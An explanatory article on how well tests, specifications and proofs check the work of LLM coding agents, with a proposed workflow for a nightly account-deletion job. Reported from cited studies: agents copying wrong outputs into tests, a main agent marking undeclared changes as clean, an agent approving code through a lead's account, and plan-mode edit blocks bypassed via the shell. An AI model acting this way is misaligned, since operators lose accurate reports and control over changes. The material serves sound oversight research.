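If an agent's own tests catch few of its errors, asking it to write more or fewer tests should make little difference. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't show what the tests contributed.

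In a more direct comparison, Chen and colleagues asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

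None of the changes in the number of solved issues was statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped. Both models that were told not to write tests solved somewhat fewer issues, and for Kimi the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The models also didn't always follow their instructions. Gemini was already writing tests for 62% of the issues, and the new instruction led it to write them for another 37%.

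The instruction also left agents other ways to check their work. SWE-bench projects come with tests written by people, which agents could still run, and bug reports often describe both the wrong behavior and the expected behavior. An agent that builds a new service from a short request has neither, so its own tests might matter more in that case. All the models date from late 2025.

All five models that wrote enough tests to analyze printed values more often than they wrote assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and only 5 assertions. A printed value has no expected result attached, so the agent decides whether the output looks right based on its own understanding of the request.

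### High scores against small bugs

Agents do very well on mutation testing, another measure of test quality. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to replace them. The researchers then made up to 120 small changes to each program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or reversing a comparison, and counted how many of the changed versions failed at least one test.

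| Author of the tests | Share of changes detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 82 |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 78 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 72 |
| Original developers | 63 |

The agents' lead over the developers shrank as projects grew. On the largest projects, between 5,000 and 10,000 lines, Codex only matched the developers. Part of the lead came from writing more tests, especially for Claude Code, whose tests covered an average of 2.2 lines each, compared with 8.5 for the developers' tests.

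These scores don't contradict the results from BOBA-Bench, because mutation testing treats the existing program as correct. A test gets credit if it passes on the original program and fails on an altered version. For the faulty deletion program above, two tests are enough for a perfect score on the obvious changes. One expects the job to erase an account with the status "inactive", and the other expects it to keep an account with the status "active". Reversing the comparison makes both tests fail, and removing the call to `erase` makes the first one fail. The tests protect the program well against later damage, but it still erases the wrong accounts.

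The agents in this study could also run finished programs. An agent can get an expected value by running the program and copying its output, which makes the test agree with the program even if the output is wrong. Pasternak and colleagues found signs of this in 675 runs of Codex. In 11.1% of them, the agent left a faulty expectation in the final tests. Some of these expectations preserved behavior that the agent had recognized as wrong. Others accepted whatever the program returned for malformed input, or had become too weak to check the intended property. The paper also cites *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) as evidence that generated tests can inherit mistakes from code the same model wrote.

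Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a payment provider. They found that among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Agents may simply have worked on code that needs more mocks. But a mock behaves the way its writer expects the real component to behave, so it can hide a false assumption, as a simulated payment provider could in the retry example.

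*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by agents with 25,000 written by people. It classed an assertion as strong if it checks something specific, such as an exact value, and not just that a value exists. 85.4% of the agents' assertions and 88.1% of the human ones were strong. Agents also tested about twice as many types of edge case per file, such as zero or an empty list. The classification doesn't consider whether the expected value is right, so "the number of remaining accounts equals 3" is a strong assertion even if the operator wanted 5.

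### Acceptance needs another party

In requirements engineering, the customer or their representative decides whether to accept the work. Human developers also test their own code and can misread a request just as an agent can, but their tests don't establish whether the customer gets what they wanted.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, but assumes for simplicity that they agree. Acceptance exists because they may differ. When an agent interprets the request, writes the program, chooses the expected results and reports success, all four steps depend on the same reading of the request. "All tests pass" then means that the program matches the agent's reading. The comparison with human development fails here because no second party takes part in the step that should catch a misreading.

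A second model may not fill that role reliably. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 programs, half of them correct and half wrong, and let them write and run their own tests. On average, the models judged 53% of the programs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

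The wrong programs were unusually hard to recognize, because their authors had already tested them and submitted them as finished. Some may also have satisfied the specification and failed only because a hidden test was too strict. The 53% therefore applies to errors that an agent's own checks have missed, which are the ones that matter here, and not to review in general.

The three strict reviewers accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs but only 37 to 52% of those by other models. We would expect this if a model resolves open points in the specification the same way when reviewing as when writing. The reviewers weren't told which model had written a program, but they may have been more likely to accept programs in their own style.

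Telling the agent that its work had failed external verification helped more. In another experiment, the agent received this message after each failed request, with no description of the fault, and had one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

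Three models that restarted from the same faulty project without the message did no better on the next request, so fresh attempts alone don't explain the gain. More specific information helped further. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests raised the share of mistakes repaired in one round from about 30% to about 46%.

The verdict in this experiment came from the developers' hidden tests, which an operator doesn't have. An operator who tries the program may notice that something is wrong, but may also raise false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta simulated these false alarms with two models by rejecting some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half removed most of the gain from the outside verdict.

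## How can a checked specification be enforced?

Checking the request does little good if the agent can ignore the answers once it starts coding. Enforcing a specification means approving it before coding starts and later comparing the program with it in a way the agent can't influence. Current tools focus mainly on approval.

### What current tools do before coding

Kiro, a development tool from Amazon Web Services, drafts a specification from the operator's prompt. Kiro's *Specs* describes the specification's three files: requirements with acceptance criteria, a design, and a list of tasks. The criteria follow the EARS templates. According to Kiro's *Requirements first*, the tool generates the design after the operator confirms the requirements. A variant called Quick Spec generates all three files without stopping for approval.

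The operator can also ask for an analysis of the requirements before the design. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* demonstrates this on a request much like the one for the deletion service, in which an owner deletes a property from a platform. The analysis has three stages:

1. A model rewrites vague criteria so that each states an observable condition and result, and adds criteria for cases that could go wrong.
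2. A model translates each criterion into formal logic several times. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true, groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few meanings dominate, the operator has to choose one. For "remove the record", the choice is between erasing the record and hiding it.
3. The solver searches the whole set for rules that conflict and situations that no rule covers.

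The second stage resembles Davis's use of ten readers, except that one model produces all the readings. The third stage checks ordinary sentences as the Coverage and Disjointness tests check tables. In an example with five rules for processing orders, the solver finds that a customer could resubmit a canceled and refunded order. In that case, one rule requires the system to fulfill the order and another forbids it.

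Each finding becomes a question with suggested answers. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* explains that the operator can also type a different answer or dismiss the question. The operator can instead let a model answer. The first stage makes some decisions without asking the operator. In the property example, it resolved a contradiction in favor of keeping the record and added a rule that nobody can delete a property with active leases. Both decisions are sensible, but an operator who doesn't read the new criteria may never notice that a model made them.

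The solver also needs domain knowledge, which requirements rarely include. Kiro asks a model for this knowledge several times and keeps the facts that come up often. If most of the answers included the false claim that every use of the deletion service updates the login record, the solver would treat it as a fact. Kiro's developers see domain knowledge as the area with the most room for improvement.

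Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, adds similar steps to existing coding agents. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) has the operator direct the agent, which does most of the work, including writing the specification. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* describes the steps. A "clarify" command asks about underspecified points and adds the answers to the specification. A "checklist" command generates questions about the quality of the requirements, and a reviewer ticks each one that the requirements satisfy. If any remain unticked before coding starts, the agent asks whether to proceed. After coding, a "converge" command compares the code with the specification and adds tasks for whatever is missing. The shorter process for small features skips the clarification and the checklist.

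GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* recommends stating what must stay the same. Its sample request for a new export function tells the agent to preserve the current filters and access rules. Agents often break such constraints when they are left unstated.

A plan mode is a simpler method, in which the agent explores the project, writes a plan, and waits for approval before editing. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a Claude Code operator can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it, and Claude starts editing after approval. When approving the plan, the operator can switch on auto mode, in which a second model blocks actions that go beyond the request. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the operator may not get to answer any after approving the plan.

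The block on editing can be incomplete. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that the company's version restricts the agent's editing tools but not the shell, so a shell command can still write to a file. This version also doesn't stop subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) from editing.

| Tool | Who writes the specification or plan | Who approves it | What happens if the agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
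| Kiro | Kiro, from the operator's prompt | The operator, except in Quick Spec | Optional tests may fail, and the operator can then change the code, the test or the requirement |
| Spec Kit | The agent, from the operator's description | A reviewer, if the operator uses the checklist | The agent looks for gaps and adds tasks to close them |
| Claude Code plan mode | Claude | The operator | The operator or a second model reviews individual actions |
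| xAI plan mode | The agent | The operator, even in automatic modes | The usual permission settings apply |

### Has anyone tested these tools independently?

No independent study from 2026 appears to have compared the same agent with and without Kiro or Spec Kit on the same tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) notes that Spec Kit had no independent academic evaluation as of April. In the closest experiment on plan modes, Liu and colleagues tested a mode they had built themselves and found no gain.

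*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tests an extension of Spec Kit in 128 runs on 32 features, so it provides little evidence about Spec Kit itself. The extension makes the agent look for evidence in the project at every stage and checks the agent's intermediate documents. A model rated the results 0.15 points higher with the extension, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that specification-driven runs took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, and the team couldn't prove that the code was better.

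An audit of a different workflow shows how enforcement can fail. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of nine pieces of work they had done with Claude Code. The operator approved every stage, and each task listed the files the agent could change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory. It had instructions to stop if any file not listed in a task had changed.

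The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four. Most of the 11 came from the environment or from requests the researchers made during the work, so many were probably harmless. But the agent also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, or took a new inventory that included them. The subagents that carried out the tasks did better, leaving only one undeclared change in the folder. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the workflow prevented.

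The weak point was that the main agent both ran the check and judged the result. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which two agents revised work in a loop. When the limit of 30 rounds was set only in the prompt, one loop ran for 67. A limit set in the harness code doesn't depend on whether the model follows it.

### Bringing back an independent judge

An operator can leave less to the coding agent's judgment by confirming expected results before the agent writes any code. This approach goes back to TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2022. A model writes several programs and tests from one request, and the user confirms or rejects a test's expected result. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with each answer and keeps the approved tests for later use.

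For the deletion service, the question might be: "This customer last logged in 200 days ago and owes us €80. After the job runs, the account is gone. Is that right?" An operator who has never thought about unpaid invoices has a good chance of noticing the problem. Confirming examples like this catches misreadings and some omissions, and may take only a minute per example, but it misses problems in any situation that nobody chose to show.

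Someone who hasn't seen the code can also write tests from the approved specification. These tests catch ordinary slips and places where the coding agent misread the text. The test writer should be a person or at least a different model, since the strict reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment accepted their own wrong programs far more often than those of other models. The main drawback is the time the operator spends settling disputes, because tests written from a specification alone often reject correct programs, as Cuadron and Gupta also found. However, a dispute may reveal a gap in the specification.

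Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, catch programs that fit only the visible tests. In the earlier calculation, two programs passed every visible test, but one had 95% of the untested behaviors right and the other 75%. If ten held-out tests were picked at random from the untested behaviors, the first program would pass all ten about 60% of the time and the second about 6%. However, holding tests out gives the agent less help with repairs. Once the operator tells it which held-out test failed, that test is no longer held out, and someone has to write a replacement.

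Property-based tests check a general rule on many random inputs. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how the tool turns EARS requirements into such rules and tests each one on hundreds or thousands of inputs. When an input breaks a rule, the tool reduces it to the smallest input that still breaks the rule. For the deletion service, the tool could create random accounts and check that the job never erases one under a legal hold. This catches combinations that nobody listed, but someone has to state the rule correctly and decide what the random accounts look like.

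Suppose a program should erase accounts after more than 90 days without a login, but erases them at exactly 90 days. If a test uses 1,000 accounts whose last login dates are spread evenly over ten years, there is only a 24% chance that any of them falls exactly 90 days back. The test should therefore include many dates close to the limit. In Kiro, these tests are optional by default.

Linking each requirement to its tests shows which requirements have no test. For the deletion job, the first check, which tried two users, would have left "every night" without a linked test. The requirement for reusable parts in the Microsoft data table would also have had no linked test. The links take work to keep up to date, and they don't show that a test checks its requirement properly.

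### What a proof can and can't settle

Formal verification goes further than testing individual examples because it proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

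Verification has long been too expensive for most software. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the Dafny programming language project. Models could lower the cost. Dafny is designed for verified programs, and its developers have proposed a tool in which a model adds the logical annotations that guide the verifier. Kleppmann expects AI to make verification cheap enough for much more software.

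Each proof covers only the property it states. If an agent proves that a library can never crash with a memory error, the library may still calculate the wrong results.

The same limit would apply to the deletion service. Let E mean that the job erases an account, and let L, U and H again stand for more than 90 days since the last login, an unpaid balance and a legal hold. An agent could prove this for every account:

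E → L ∧ ¬U ∧ ¬H

In words, the job erases an account only if its user has been away for more than 90 days, owes nothing and is not under a legal hold. A program that never erases anything also has this property. To rule it out, we need the reverse as well:

L ∧ ¬U ∧ ¬H → E

Together, the two statements determine exactly which accounts the job erases. But L refers to the recorded login, so even a program proved to satisfy both statements would erase the accounts of customers who connect through other software. In terms of W, S ⊢ R, the proof shows that the program meets S, but it doesn't show that W is true or that R is what the operator wants. If the agent also chose the property, the proof may only show that the program matches the agent's misreading.

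### Specifications that a model drafted

In all the tools described above, a model writes most of the specification. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, checked such drafts for smells. They had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements for two existing programs, a student-built ride-hiring platform and the desktop version of the messaging application Mattermost. People found smells in 38 (24.5%) of the 155 requirements that the model had labeled free of them.

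This doesn't mean that a quarter of the requirements were defective. The most common smells were several demands in one sentence (12 cases) and the passive voice (11), which has at most a weak effect on human readers. Reviewers marked only 8 requirements as ambiguous, about 5%. Their agreement on smells was only 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and two of the researchers had to settle the differences. The experiment shows that a model's own label can't replace a check, though it used one small model and a stronger one might do better.

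Another result matters more for operators who let an agent describe an existing system. Korn and colleagues asked the model to include some requirements that the code did not meet, but reviewers judged that the code already met 73.8% of those it supplied. The model tended to describe what the program did, even when told to do otherwise. A specification drafted from code could therefore turn a bug into a requirement.

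### Approval without reading

The person approving a specification is supposed to catch these errors, but most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Some found agents' long documents hard to get through. In the public projects the study examined, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Colleagues may have discussed the files elsewhere, but there is little sign of it in the record.

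Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. For 71 of 263 such changes, an agent had submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account.

Reading only part of a specification can be reasonable, because the goal, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria describe what the operator wants, while much of the rest is there to help the agent. In the interviews by Agarwal and colleagues, people who took charge of the acceptance criteria or reviewed the agent's tests mostly didn't complain about verification. This is only an association, but it suggests that an operator with half an hour should spend it on the acceptance criteria or the agent's tests.

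It also helps to require more than a click from the operator. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on AI when they had to act before accepting its output. An operator can approve a finished "Then" line without reading it, but has to think about the case to fill in a missing one.

### The deletion request from check to acceptance

The following sequence combines these measures for the task "Delete the accounts of inactive users every night." Nobody has tested the full sequence. The last column marks each point where a person decides.

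| Step | What happens | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | The agent reads the code and records without editing anything. It lists possible meanings, missing cases and assumptions, and counts the accounts with no recent login that still send requests. | – |
| 2. Ask | The agent asks only what the project can't answer. | The operator, with the accountant and customer support: what counts as activity, how many days must pass, and what happens to debtors and legal holds |
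| 3. Check the rules | The agent puts the answers into a table of conditions, and a separate program looks for gaps and conflicts. | The operator: the outcome for each gap or conflict |
| 4. Set limits | An administrator gives the agent a copy of the database and no password for the live one. | The operator: what the agent may read, change and run |
| 5. Confirm examples | The agent proposes ten accounts, including one with a blank login date, and leaves the outcomes empty. | The operator: the outcome for each account, and whether to approve the specification |
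| 6. Write tests | A colleague or a different model writes tests without seeing any code, links each requirement to a test and holds some tests back. | The operator: what to expect where the specification is silent |
| 7. Build | The agent writes the program and can run the visible tests but not edit them. | The operator: any change to the specification |
| 8. Judge | A system that the agent can't control runs all the tests. | The operator: whether a disputed failure is the fault of the program, the test or the specification |
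| 9. Rehearse | The job lists the accounts it would erase and leaves them untouched. | The accountant and customer support: which accounts don't belong on the list |
| 10. Start | The job blocks accounts for 30 days before erasing them. | The operator: whether to accept the work and allow permanent erasure |

Step 4 shouldn't rely on instructions alone, because an agent without the live password can't erase real accounts by mistake. The operator should still state the limits. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but never did when the prompt ended with a list of what it was and wasn't allowed to do.

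Step 9 is meant to catch false assumptions that survived the first eight steps. For example, the list might include customers who stay signed in on their phones for months, and someone in customer support might recognize a name. If that happens, the specification has to change, and the work returns to step 2.

If all these decisions take people three hours in total and restoring wrongly erased accounts takes 40, as in the earlier example, the sequence saves time overall when it prevents such a mistake in more than about one job in 13. For a change to the format of a log file, one question and one confirmed example would probably be enough.
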